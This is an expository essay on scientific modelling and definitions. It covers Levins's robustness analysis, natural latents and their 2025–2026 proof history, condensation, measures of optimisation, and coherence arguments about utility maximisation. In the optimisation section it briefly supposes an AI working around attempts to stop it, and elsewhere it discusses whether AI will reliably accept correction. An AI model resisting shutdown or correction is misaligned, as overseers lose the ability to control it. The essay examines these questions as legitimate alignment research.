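The second model includes the first as the case where α is zero, so they considered it more general. Levins agreed that this was true mathematically but not biologically. If r is 0.1 and α is −0.000001, the population stops growing at 100,000, but if α is exactly zero, it grows forever. A biologist who adds the term must also look for crowding, and in a model with a term for everything that might matter somewhere, most of the terms would be zero.

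Levins took the same attitude to definitions. Ecologists speak of a species' niche breadth, the range of conditions in which it does well. Levins wanted a measure B that equals N for a species spread evenly over N habitats, lies between 1 and 2 for a species that uses two habitats unevenly, and adds up when two equally broad niches that don't overlap are merged. If pᵢ is the share of the species in habitat i, two formulas meet these requirements:

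log B = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and 1/B = Σ pᵢ².

A species with 90% of its members in one habitat and 10% in another has a niche breadth of 1.38 by the first formula and 1.22 by the second, which gives less weight to rarely used habitats. Levins applied both to fruit flies from 21 collections in Puerto Rico. *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than a species labelled X6 by the first formula (14.4 to 13.9) but a narrower one by the second (10.5 to 12.0). Levins wrote that neither formula was the "true" measure, and advised biologists to publish both until they learned which led to better predictions.

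### When flawed models agree

Since every model is partly false, Levins needed a way to decide which results to believe. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. If the models agree on a result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

One of Levins's examples is that species evolve broader niches in uncertain environments. Suppose a specialist insect multiplies its numbers by 1.8 per generation in wet conditions and by 0.2 in dry ones, a generalist multiplies by 0.9 in both, and conditions are wet 60% of the time. If wet and dry patches lie so close together that every insect experiences both, the specialist's average growth factor is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16, which is higher than the generalist's. If each generation is instead entirely wet or entirely dry, the factors multiply across generations. The specialist's typical growth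 factor is then 1.8^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or about 0.75, and the generalist does better. Levins reached the same conclusion with a model of two distinct environments, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that followed the inheritance of a single gene.

He contrasted this with the fragile result that populations with a higher natural growth rate r are smaller on average. Biologists could derive this result from the logistic equation, in which a population grows towards a limit K. But the derivation depended on a side effect of the equation, which is that a high r also makes the population fall faster when it exceeds K. Adding predators can reverse the result. If K is 1,000 and predators remove a tenth of the population per unit of time, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

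Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models is not evidence. Weisberg (2005) sets out their argument in *Robustness Analysis*. If a theorist knows that at least one of the models is true, anything that follows from all of them is true. But if the models are all false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing and may reflect only an assumption they share.

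*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) illustrates the objection with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Members of two groups live on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if they want only a third of their neighbours to be like them, the groups end up living apart. Suppose some result holds in every version of the model, however far each resident can see. We can conclude that it holds in a real city only if one of those versions describes the city correctly, and they may all omit the same thing, such as house prices.

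Levins replied that a model is not simply true or false. It combines a core that biologists have reason to believe or want to test with other assumptions that they add for convenience. If the core implies a result when combined with every possible alternative for those other assumptions, then the core alone implies the result. Biologists usually can't check every alternative, so in practice they conclude that the core usually implies the result. Levins thought this was unexciting as a theorem but might be good biology.

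Weisberg shows how this works with a standard model of predators and prey. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = abVP − mP,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate of capture, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. Both populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Over a full cycle the growth per head of each must average zero, so the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab). Now spray a pesticide that harms both, which lowers r and raises m. If a is 0.01, b is 0.1, r falls from 1 to 0.8 and m rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the predators fall from 100 to 80 and the prey increase from 500 to 700.

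If the prey also have a limit of 2,000, the cycles die out, but the pesticide still helps the prey. They again increase from 500 to 700, while the predators fall from 75 to 52. The pesticide's effect, unlike the endless cycles, therefore doesn't depend on the simplification of leaving out this limit. Weisberg states that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators if the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators and the deaths of predators mostly control the number of prey. Finding out whether a particular field meets this condition requires observation.

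According to Houkes and colleagues, philosophers now generally agree that robustness alone is not evidence about the world, though some think it can raise confidence in a result when observations support the core. In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that a successful derivation is a logical truth, and that learning a logical truth cannot make anything more probable. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that this applies only to reasoners who already know everything their assumptions imply, and that anyone else who learns that a result doesn't need some doubtful assumption has a reason to credit the core instead. Lehtinen accepts that this reason is not yet empirical support, which has to come from evidence for the core or for other results that depend on it.

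Disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement to a theorist who wants to know whether a restriction has hidden something. Houkes and colleagues describe how AnneMarie Borg and colleagues used a different kind of model to try to reproduce a published result about how scientists share information. Several other models had reproduced the result, but theirs did not, and the failure helped them identify the assumptions responsible. Similarly, economists found the mark-ups hidden in Solow's measure of productivity because a second measure disagreed with it.

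### Whether a concept without a definition is confused

In searching for true names, Wentworth instead expects a sound concept to have a right definition that researchers can find. In the comments on *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Shimi warned about neat definitions and claimed more broadly that there isn't always a right operationalisation (an exact version of a vague idea). Wentworth replied that when there isn't one, the concepts were usually "fundamentally confused in the first place".

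Another commenter compared Shimi's warning to the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest, and eventually deny that it exists. The commenter accepted that agency can probably be formalised, since human brains already have it, but wanted researchers to explain why they expected a simple formal version.

Wentworth's answer is difficult to test, because any failure to find a definition can count as a sign of confusion. But it describes some cases well. Carnap found that "confirmation" had covered two different relations, and "niche breadth" may also cover more than one quantity. Wentworth and Levins could both accept two formulas for niche breadth. Wentworth would then expect each new concept to eventually get a single right definition, whereas Levins thought that definitions change with the problem and saw no reason for this to stop.

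His example was natural selection. Early geneticists asked whether weak selection could change a population at all, and for that question they could treat its strength as constant. Later geneticists asked whether a varying environment could reduce genetic diversity, so they let the strength of selection vary at random. That assumption was useless when they then asked whether populations can adapt to a changing environment, because a population can adapt only to changes that last for a while.

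### Agency and life

Wyeth applies a similar view to agency in *We are confused about agency*. The title is a common saying in agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents, and Wyeth is about 65% confident that the saying is wrong. Wyeth compares agency to life. Biologists know principles that apply to all living things, such as evolution and thermodynamic limits, but they also study many different mechanisms and don't expect one formula to cover them. Wyeth thinks maximising expected utility describes ideal agents well, but doubts that an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power exists.

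When a commenter asked for a definition, Wyeth described agents as a cluster of things that share properties such as learning and planning, with no sharp boundary. Wyeth counted a nematode worm, a robot arm and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution. Wyeth considered a thermostat either a very weak agent or not one at all, and thought it only sometimes useful to call the United Kingdom an agent. Wyeth would rather discuss which properties of a given algorithm matter for safety than settle such cases.

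One commenter thought the comparison with life supported the opposite conclusion. A biologist before Darwin could also have said that life was varied and that people already knew a lot about it, while missing the most important idea in the subject. Wyeth replied that the theory of agency is probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that this describes what a clean theory would look like if one existed, and doesn't show that one does.

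Wyeth advises working on narrower problems, such as what it means for an AI to accept correction reliably. One commenter objected that an AI may change itself, so researchers who understand only one of its properties can't tell whether that property will last. To find out, they may need the general theory that Wyeth thinks they can do without.

Other critics complain that work in agent foundations often goes from a metaphor to a formalism without stating the assumptions that connect them, so readers can't tell which real systems a theorem is about. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends the field as something between mathematics and science. It studies a real phenomenon using almost entirely mathematical methods, and researchers are still deciding which mathematical objects to use. Altair sees no use for experiments at this stage, because powerful agents don't exist yet and existing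 AI models don't show the behaviour in question. The precedent for this approach is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without experiments.

Altair's defence explains why some assumptions are still unsettled, but not why researchers should leave them unstated. A reply to the post argued that humans and current AI systems are agents to some degree, so if a theory can't be tested on either, there is little reason to trust it about stronger agents. The reply also suggested that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory.

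People trust computability theory partly because it passed a strict version of Levins's test. Turing defined computation by what a Turing machine can do, and Alonzo Church defined it with rules for rewriting formulas. The two definitions look very different but pick out exactly the same functions. Theorists can test definitions of agency and related concepts in the same way.

### Two definitions of optimisation

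Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 to measure optimisation by how high the actual outcome ranks among all the possible outcomes. If a fraction f of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the actual one, the optimisation power is −log₂ f bits. In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition based on the process, in which an optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed.

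A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls until friction stops it at the bottom, and if we push it up the side it rolls back. The ball and bowl are therefore an optimising system in Flint's sense. If we divide the inside of the bowl into 1,024 equal cells, with one lower than all the others, the ball stops in that lowest cell. If lower cells rank higher, only 1 cell in 1,024 is at least as good as this result, so Yudkowsky's measure gives log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

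Now suppose someone draws a ticket from a box of 1,024, ranked from best to worst, and happens to draw the best one. Yudkowsky's measure again gives 10 bits. But by Flint's definition there was no optimisation, because the best ticket was no more likely to be drawn than any other, and if the person puts it back and draws again, the result will almost certainly be worse.

The definitions also give different results for the ball if someone prefers it to be high up. Every cell is then at least as good as the lowest one, so f is 1 and the ball scores 0 bits. Flint's definition doesn't use a ranking, so its result stays the same.

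| Case | Yudkowsky's measure | Flint's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ball settles in the lowest cell, lower is better | 10 bits | Optimising system |
| Ball settles in the lowest cell, higher is better | 0 bits | Optimising system |
| One lucky draw of the best ticket | 10 bits | Not an optimising system |

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't account for whether the outcome would happen again. If 1,024 people each draw from their own box, on average one will score 10 bits by luck. Repeating the test helps rule out luck, because the ball scores 10 bits every time, while random draws average about 1.4. The score also depends on how someone divides the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "in the lowest cell" and "somewhere else", the same ball scores 1 bit.

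Flint's definition leaves out how good the result is, and for whom. It also excludes plans that work only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose someone sets up a long row of dominoes that rings a bell when the last one falls, then tips the first and leaves the room. Very few arrangements of dominoes would ring the bell, so the result scores many bits. But moving a single domino could stop the chain, and nothing in the room would put the domino back.

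A researcher who wants to know whether an AI will work around attempts to stop it needs something like Flint's definition, while one who wants to know how unusual the AI's results are needs something like Yudkowsky's. A conclusion that held under both definitions would be more credible than one that depended on only one of them. But Orzack and Sober's objection applies here too, because both definitions start from a set of possibilities that someone has specified in advance, so neither covers behavior that nobody thought to include.

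## Whether the excluded cases reduce to the included ones: natural latents

When John Wentworth and David Lorell narrowed their definition of a natural latent, they hoped to show that they could convert every excluded case into an included one with little added error. In August 2025 they published what they thought was a proof, then rewrote their main paper around the narrower definition. Two readers found a mistake in the proof. Lorell produced a correct one a year later, but it still allows a very large added error.

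### What two observations share

Natural latents belong to Wentworth's search for true names. The aim is to define the kind of concept that different minds would all arrive at, so that an AI asked to grow tulips would mean the same thing by "tulip" as we do. *A visual guide to natural latents* uses the example of a field of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips. A plant's height helps us guess its colour, but not once we know its species. We can also tell the species from either height or colour alone. The species therefore captures all the information that height and colour share, and nothing else.

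To make this exact, we need a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is the sum that Levins used for niche breadth. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a constant has none. H(X|Y) is the entropy that X has on average once we know Y, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the difference, H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose there are ten possible heights, five for each species, and likewise ten colours. Half the plants are tulips, and within a species every combination is equally likely. The height then has an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Learning the colour leaves five possible heights, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so height and colour share 1 bit.

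Now let X and Y be any two observations and Λ a latent variable. Both versions of the definition include a mediation condition,

I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε,

which means that X and Y share at most ε bits once we know Λ. Both also include two redundancy conditions, but they differ in what these require. In the narrower, "deterministic" version, the conditions are

H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε,

so either observation alone almost settles what Λ is. In the broader, "stochastic" version, they are

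I(Λ;X|Y) ≤ ε and I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε,

so once we know one observation, the other tells us almost nothing more about Λ. The species of a plant meets all these conditions with ε = 0.

Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because an observation can't give us more information about Λ than we are missing. The reverse is false. Let Λ be the species together with the result of a fair coin toss unrelated to the plant. Knowing the height still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ, so the deterministic conditions fail. Learning the colour as well doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the stochastic conditions hold exactly.

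### How a natural latent guarantees translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X and Y but explain them with different latent variables. Each latent mediates between X and Y, meaning it accounts for everything they have in common. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent, whatever it is, determines hers, so that a translation must exist.

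The main theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant, and its proof in the exact case is short. Let B be Bob's latent, and let Alice's latent A be a function of X and also of Y, so that A = f(X) = g(Y). Fix a value of B, and let p be the probability that A equals a given that value. X and Y are independent given B, so the probability that f(X) and g(Y) both equal a is p². But f(X) and g(Y) are always equal, so this probability is also p. Therefore p = p², so p is 0 or 1. This is true for every a, so B determines A.

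The theorem also survives small errors, because

H(A|B) ≤ I(X;Y|B) + H(A|X) + H(A|Y).

If all three terms on the right are small, Bob's latent leaves little doubt about Alice's.

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is also a mediator itself, so any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's mediator determines her latent only if her latent is natural. X is a mediator because X and Y are independent given X, and Y is a mediator for the same reason, so Bob might use either as his latent. If every mediator determines Alice's latent, then X and Y each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

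Alice doesn't have the same guarantee when latents are stochastic. If her latent includes a private coin toss, Bob's latent can't determine it. In an earlier version of *Natural Latents*, dated March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell guaranteed only that Alice's latent adds no information about the observations once Bob's is known, and they needed the extra assumption that the two latents are independent given the observations.

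Suppose X is a fair random bit, independent of Y. Alice's latent is a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and Bob's latent is 1 if the toss differs from X and 0 if it matches. Neither latent by itself reveals anything about X, so each is a stochastic natural latent, but together they reveal X exactly. Alice can avoid the problem by replacing her latent with a fresh random draw that depends only on the observations. This step is unnecessary for deterministic natural latents, because a function of the observations contains no private noise.

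### What the narrower definition excludes

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol tosses it 2,000 times, and X is the first 1,000 results and Y is the second 1,000. X and Y are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates perfectly. Let M be the side that came up more often in X. X determines M, and Y nearly does, because the two batches rarely have different majorities unless the coin is close to fair. On average, Y leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M. By the inequality above, the bias determines M to within 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits.

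The exact bias, however, is not a deterministic natural latent. It has infinitely many digits, and no finite number of tosses reveals them all, so H(Λ|X) is infinite. But its stochastic errors are modest. The first 1,000 tosses provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the next 1,000 add only about 0.5.

The narrower definition thus excludes the most obvious description of the coin. This matters only if no included latent does nearly as well. M does not, because it leaves unexplained 2.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits that the two batches share. A better choice records only which of 16 equal ranges contains the proportion of heads in the first batch. The table gives approximate errors in bits.

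| Latent | Version of the definition | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | Stochastic | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Exact bias | Deterministic | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Majority in the first batch | Deterministic | 2.9 | 0 and 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Proportion of heads, in 16 ranges | Deterministic | 0.6 | 0 and 0.7 | 1.3 |

Using 16 ranges discards the digits of the bias that the tosses can't determine, and the total error is only about 1.3 times that of the exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that a replacement of this kind always exists.

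### A bounty, a proof and a flaw

Wentworth and Lorell had known about the choice between the two definitions for some time. *Natural Latents: The Math*, from the end of 2023, introduced the stochastic version. In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* showed that the deterministic version allowed much shorter proofs and better error bounds but lost some theoretical tools. Wentworth and Lorell still used the broader stochastic version in their first paper because they wanted results general enough to apply to real systems. They later called that paper mediocre, mainly because of the caveat about independent latents.

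When all the errors are zero, the narrower definition loses nothing. Suppose Λ is a stochastic natural latent for height and colour. If a certain height and a certain colour can occur in the same plant, each must give the same probabilities for Λ, because once we know one, the other adds no information about Λ. We can therefore work out those probabilities from the height alone or from the colour alone, so they form a deterministic natural latent. In the coin-toss example, every tulip's height gives "certainly a tulip, and a 50% chance of heads", which is equivalent to "tulip". When the errors are small but not zero, the height and the colour may give slightly different probabilities, and it is no longer clear which ones to treat as the same.

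In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that covered this case. They wanted it to show that if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, then a deterministic one exists with errors of at most 2ε or 3ε, though they would consider somewhat larger multiples.

Nobody claimed the money, and on 22 August they published a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a multiple of 9. One reader illustrated the theorem with a room whose temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Given the temperature, neither observation helps us predict the other, but neither reveals the exact temperature. The proof had three steps:

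1. Replace the temperature with one drawn at random from those that fit the state of the mirror, ignoring the person's skin. Once we know the state of the mirror, the skin then tells us nothing about the new temperature, so one redundancy error is zero. Wentworth and Lorell called this resampling.
2. Adjust the latent until no error can shrink without another growing.
3. Merge all the temperatures that give the same probabilities for the mirror. This leaves roughly two values, "cold enough for fog" and "not cold enough".

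They wrote that they now expected to "largely abandon" stochastic latents, and in early September they released the rewritten paper.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof instead, hoping to improve the multiple. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw. The proof's first step relied on an earlier result that resampling increases the errors by at most a fixed multiple. To prove that result, Wentworth and Lorell had used an approximation that is accurate only when two probabilities are nearly equal. They had tried to ensure this by shrinking both probabilities until the gap between their square roots was tiny. But shrinking 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.000004 and 0.000001 reduces that gap from 0.1 to 0.001, while the first number is still four times the second.

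Harwood and Gillen also found a case in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. They first suspected their own software. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and attributed them to numerical error. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen then showed that no fixed multiple is large enough to bound the error in every case.

The theorems about Alice and Bob were unaffected, because their proofs don't use the conversion. But Wentworth and Lorell had lost their reason for stating the theorems only for deterministic latents. They could still find a deterministic replacement for one system at a time, as with the 16 ranges, but they couldn't show that every stochastic natural latent had one.

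### How much worse the best replacement can be

In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported a computer search for pairs of variables whose best deterministic latent is much worse than their best stochastic one. The largest ratio they found between the total errors was about 1.82. They still thought the conjecture was true.

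We can reproduce this figure with two bits that are each 0 half the time and agree 89% of the time, so they share 0.5 bits of information. One deterministic option is a constant latent, which accounts for none of the shared information and so has a mediation error of 0.5 bits. Another is a copy of the first bit, which accounts for all of it, but knowing the second bit still leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the copy. No other function of the two bits does better.

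One compromise is a stochastic latent that takes the bits' shared value 95% of the time and the opposite value 5% of the time when they agree, and is a coin toss when they disagree. Its mediation error is about 0.07 and its redundancy errors are about 0.10 each, for a total of about 0.275. The ratio of 0.5 to 0.275 is 1.82. For variables with three values, most of the largest ratios were about 1.79. Searches over larger variables were less reliable because the program often returned latents that weren't the best available.

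Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, had pointed out that copying one variable, or using a constant, always gives a deterministic latent with a total error of at most

min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)].

Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that no stochastic latent could have an error below some fixed fraction of this quantity, which would have proved the conjecture. A commenter disproved this with an example. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. All three quantities in the formula equal k bits, but the shared half is a natural latent with zero error. A proof therefore needs a latent suited to each pair of variables, because the two all-purpose ones are sometimes far too inaccurate.

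### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways of getting AI models to write it. The theorem concerns any X and Y with finitely many possible values. It states that some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

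for every latent Λ, where C is the same number for all X and Y. The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of Λ. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and Lorell's proof worked for that version too with small adjustments. This is good evidence that the computer checked the intended statement.

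Lorell's value for C was 1,771. Anthropic's Fable model lowered it to 698, and a later proof lowered it to 96. There is also a proof that C must be at least 1.948. That is higher than any ratio Harwood and Gillen had reported, so their searches missed some of the worst cases.

The theorem limits the sum of the errors. One researcher would have preferred a stronger version, in which Γ has no more mediation error than Λ and its redundancy errors are at most a fixed multiple of Λ's. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. X and Y share 0.531 bits, and H(X|Y) is 0.469 bits. Let Λ reveal X 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.531, or 0.526 bits. One of its redundancy errors is 1% of 0.469, or 0.0047 bits, and the other is zero.

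A constant Γ has a mediation error of 0.531, just over the limit of 0.526. Any Γ that isn't constant has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469, which is 100 times those of Λ. If Λ revealed X only 0.1% of the time, the ratio would be 1,000, so no fixed multiple of Λ's errors can serve as a general bound. The counterexample doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem, because a copy of X has a total error of only 0.469, compared with 0.530 for Λ and 0.531 for the constant.

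Λ can achieve this because it can mix two strategies in any proportion, for example by revealing X 1% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. A function of X and Y cannot mix strategies in this way, so when the limit on mediation error falls just below what a constant can meet, the function must be much more informative. If we relax the limit by any fixed amount, the constant becomes acceptable again whenever Λ reveals X rarely enough.

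### What the conversion leaves open

The narrower definition now meets the usual test for a restriction without loss of generality, since every excluded case has a replacement with a known bound on its error. But with C at 96, the bound is too loose to be of much use. The exact bias of Carol's coin has a total error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits, while a constant latent already achieves 3.9. For any two bits, either a constant or a copy has a total error of at most 0.5, so the theorem improves on those two only if the stochastic error is below about 0.005. If C were 2, the bound for the coin would be about 2 bits, and for any two bits the theorem would improve on the constant and the copy whenever the stochastic error was below 0.25.

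The proof also gives theorists little help in finding Γ. Lorell described the proof as too ugly to write out in prose. He would like a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent. He expects a proof with a nearly optimal constant to reveal more about why the theorem is true than one with a constant in the hundreds.

With more than two observations, redundancy can be defined in two ways. The strong form requires each observation alone to approximately determine the latent, while the weak form requires only that the remaining observations together do so when any one is left out. Another researcher, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, has since proved conversion theorems in Lean for both forms and any number of observations, but the bounds depend on that number. The researcher doubts that the conversion matters much to the wider study of natural abstractions.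 Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds also get worse as the number of observations grows. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, they recommend treating the first 500 as one observation and the last 500 as another.

More basically, the theorem compares two definitions without showing that either applies. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be worked out from X alone and from Y alone, and X and Y are independent given that quantity. Many pairs of variables don't come close to meeting this condition. The two bits that agree 89% of the time have only 0.5 bits of mutual information, and their best deterministic latent has an error of 0.5, no better than a latent that explains nothing. The best stochastic latent has a slightly lower error, but neither definition yields a clean concept for these bits.

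Translation is guaranteed only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y and divide what they see into X and Y in the same way, and if Bob's latent explains the whole connection between X and Y. According to the visual guide, a latent is natural only relative to a set of data. If someone painted every tulip blue, an agent that had learned to recognise tulips by their colour would have to change its model.

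### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has similar aims to natural latents but covers more cases. Demski introduced it to a wider audience in *Condensation* (2025). A natural latent is a single variable that all the observations share, while condensation allows a separate latent for every group of observations, contributing only to the members of that group. *Condensation and relevance* compares the record of which latents contribute to which observations to a library's card catalogue, which a reader uses to find the right books.

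The latents that contribute to an observation must together determine it. To score a model on any set of observations, we add up the entropy of all the latents that contribute to at least one of them, counting only what each adds to the broader latents above it. This total can't be less than the entropy of the observations. Condensation is perfect if the total equals that entropy for every set of observations.

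For example, let a, b and c be independent fair bits, and let X consist of a and b, Y of a and c, and Z of b and c. Any variable that is determined by each of the three observations alone must be constant, and a constant doesn't explain why X and Y share a. The three observations therefore have no natural latent in the strong sense. But they have a perfect condensation, with a, b and c as the latents, each contributing to two observations. The latents that contribute to any one observation have 2 bits of entropy, and those that contribute to any two have 3, the same as the observations themselves.

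We can also turn any natural latent into a condensation with at most twice the error, by letting it contribute to every observation and adding, for each observation, a latent that contributes only to that observation. Conversely, a condensation yields a natural latent in the weak sense for any group of observations. To get one in the strong sense, we need the group to have almost no structure that only some of its members share.

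The wider definition gives a weaker guarantee of translation. If Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation, their individual latents may not match, but each latent combined with all the broader ones above it matches its counterpart. Suppose they both study points that form clusters, and the clusters form larger groups. Alice records the position of each cluster's centre on a map, and Bob records its distance and direction from the centre of its group. Bob's record for one cluster determines Alice's only when combined with the position of the group's centre.

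Perfect condensation is rare with real data, because a single data point doesn't reveal the exact centre of its cluster. *Research directions in condensation* describes a case that comes close, where the latents are the biases of several dice and each observation gives some information about certain dice. When condensation is only approximate, information can leak from one latent into its neighbours. The theorem may then guarantee only that Bob can recover one of Alice's concepts from a somewhat larger collection of his own concepts.

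Condensation also excludes some simple cases. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these variables are independent, but they determine the third, so all three together have only 2 bits of entropy. A model that stores them separately uses 3 bits. A model with only X and Y as latents uses 2 bits in total, but it needs both latents to recover Z, which has only 1 bit of entropy. No model of X, Y and Z achieves a perfect score.

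## Whether the general definition still rules anything out: agency and causal abstraction

Few pairs of variables have a natural latent, even approximately. The usual definition of an agent, as something that maximises a utility function, has the opposite problem. Everything qualifies unless the definition also restricts what the utility may depend on.

### Any behaviour maximises something

A policy π is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible history, meaning everything that has happened so far. Define the utility of a complete history h as

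U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π ends up with a history worth 1 whatever its environment does, and no history is worth more, so π maximises expected utility. The argument works for any π, so saying that an agent maximises some utility function rules out no policy.

A ban on constant utility functions, which make every policy optimal, would be easy to add but would not exclude U. A policy that departs from π with probability p has expected utility 1 − p under U, so the only optimal policies are π and those that depart from it with probability 0.

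Rohin Shah used a version of this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* to criticise an argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems, which show that an agent that breaks certain rules of rational choice is using a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A very capable AI would make no such mistakes that people could notice, so it would look like an expected utility maximiser, and many people think such maximisers are dangerous.

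Shah replied that a robot that constantly twitches also maximises expected utility. So does an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and one that follows a table of actions filled in at random. None of them has a goal in the ordinary sense. A slightly wrong utility function also isn't always dangerous. If U mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the only harm may be a stubbed toe. Shah accepted that people may well build AI systems with goals, but the theorems don't establish what people will build.

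### Restricting utility to states

The definition rules something out if utility may depend only on the agent's current state. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to either of the others. It receives u(A), u(B) or u(C) at each step, depending on where it is. An agent that cycles endlessly from A to B to C and back averages

(u(A) + u(B) + u(C)) / 3

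per step. An agent that goes to the best state and stays there averages the largest of the three numbers in the long run. The mean of three numbers equals the largest only when all three are equal, so endless cycling is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between the states. If the values are 0, 0 and 1, the cycling agent gets a third of what it could have had.

Wentworth and Lorell prove a more general result in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. Their agent cares only about the state at some final time, and its world is deterministic. Let V(X) be the best final value that the agent can still reach from state X. Suppose that at the same time step, a policy moves to X from one state and to Y from another, although both moves were possible from each state. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies that V(X) is at least V(Y), and the second implies the reverse, so the two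 are equal. The final states that the policy reaches from X and from Y must then be equally good. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only if the agent values every final state equally. In every other case, Wentworth and Lorell show how to construct a non-constant utility function that makes the policy optimal.

The definition excludes, for example, a policy of always staying where you are when you could go anywhere. A rock behaves this way, so if we describe it as able to move, it maximises only a constant utility function. If we describe it as unable to move, it has only one policy, which is optimal for any utility function. What the definition excludes therefore also depends on which options the theorist says were available.

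The theorem also requires that the agent receive no reward before the end. If a theorist can choose a reward for each action at each step, any policy becomes optimal again, because the theorist can reward whatever the policy does. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a claim about utility over particular things, which the theorist has to name.

Defining outcomes as "states" doesn't rule out the cycle if the state also records where the agent was one step earlier. There are then nine states, such as "in B, having come from A". If the three that occur in the cycle have a value of 1 and the other six have a value of 0, cycling is optimal without any indifference. The real world contains many such records, including people's memories. Theorists therefore have to decide which features of the world count as outcomes, and a rule strict enough to exclude the cycle may also exclude a tourist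 who wants to visit three cities in turn, or someone who cares about having kept a promise.

Grace (2021) replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the coherence arguments still matter because they describe a pressure on agents. An agent that acts inconsistently on its preferences loses out by its own standards, so it has a reason to become more consistent. Training may add to the pressure, since developers who reward results will tend to discard a program that keeps undoing its own work. Both are plausible reasons to expect advanced AI to have goals, but they rely on facts about how AI systems develop and don't affect the vacuity proof.

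### Why simplicity isn't enough

Another response is to allow any utility function but prefer simple ones. The function in the vacuity proof seems contrived because it contains a copy of the policy, whereas "win at chess" is short.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this doesn't work for finding out what someone wants. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and includes all the person's biases. They assume an observer already knows the person's whole policy π and is looking for a pair with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. The table lists four pairs that fit equally well.

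| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 otherwise | The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly this |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 otherwise | The person always does what they least want |
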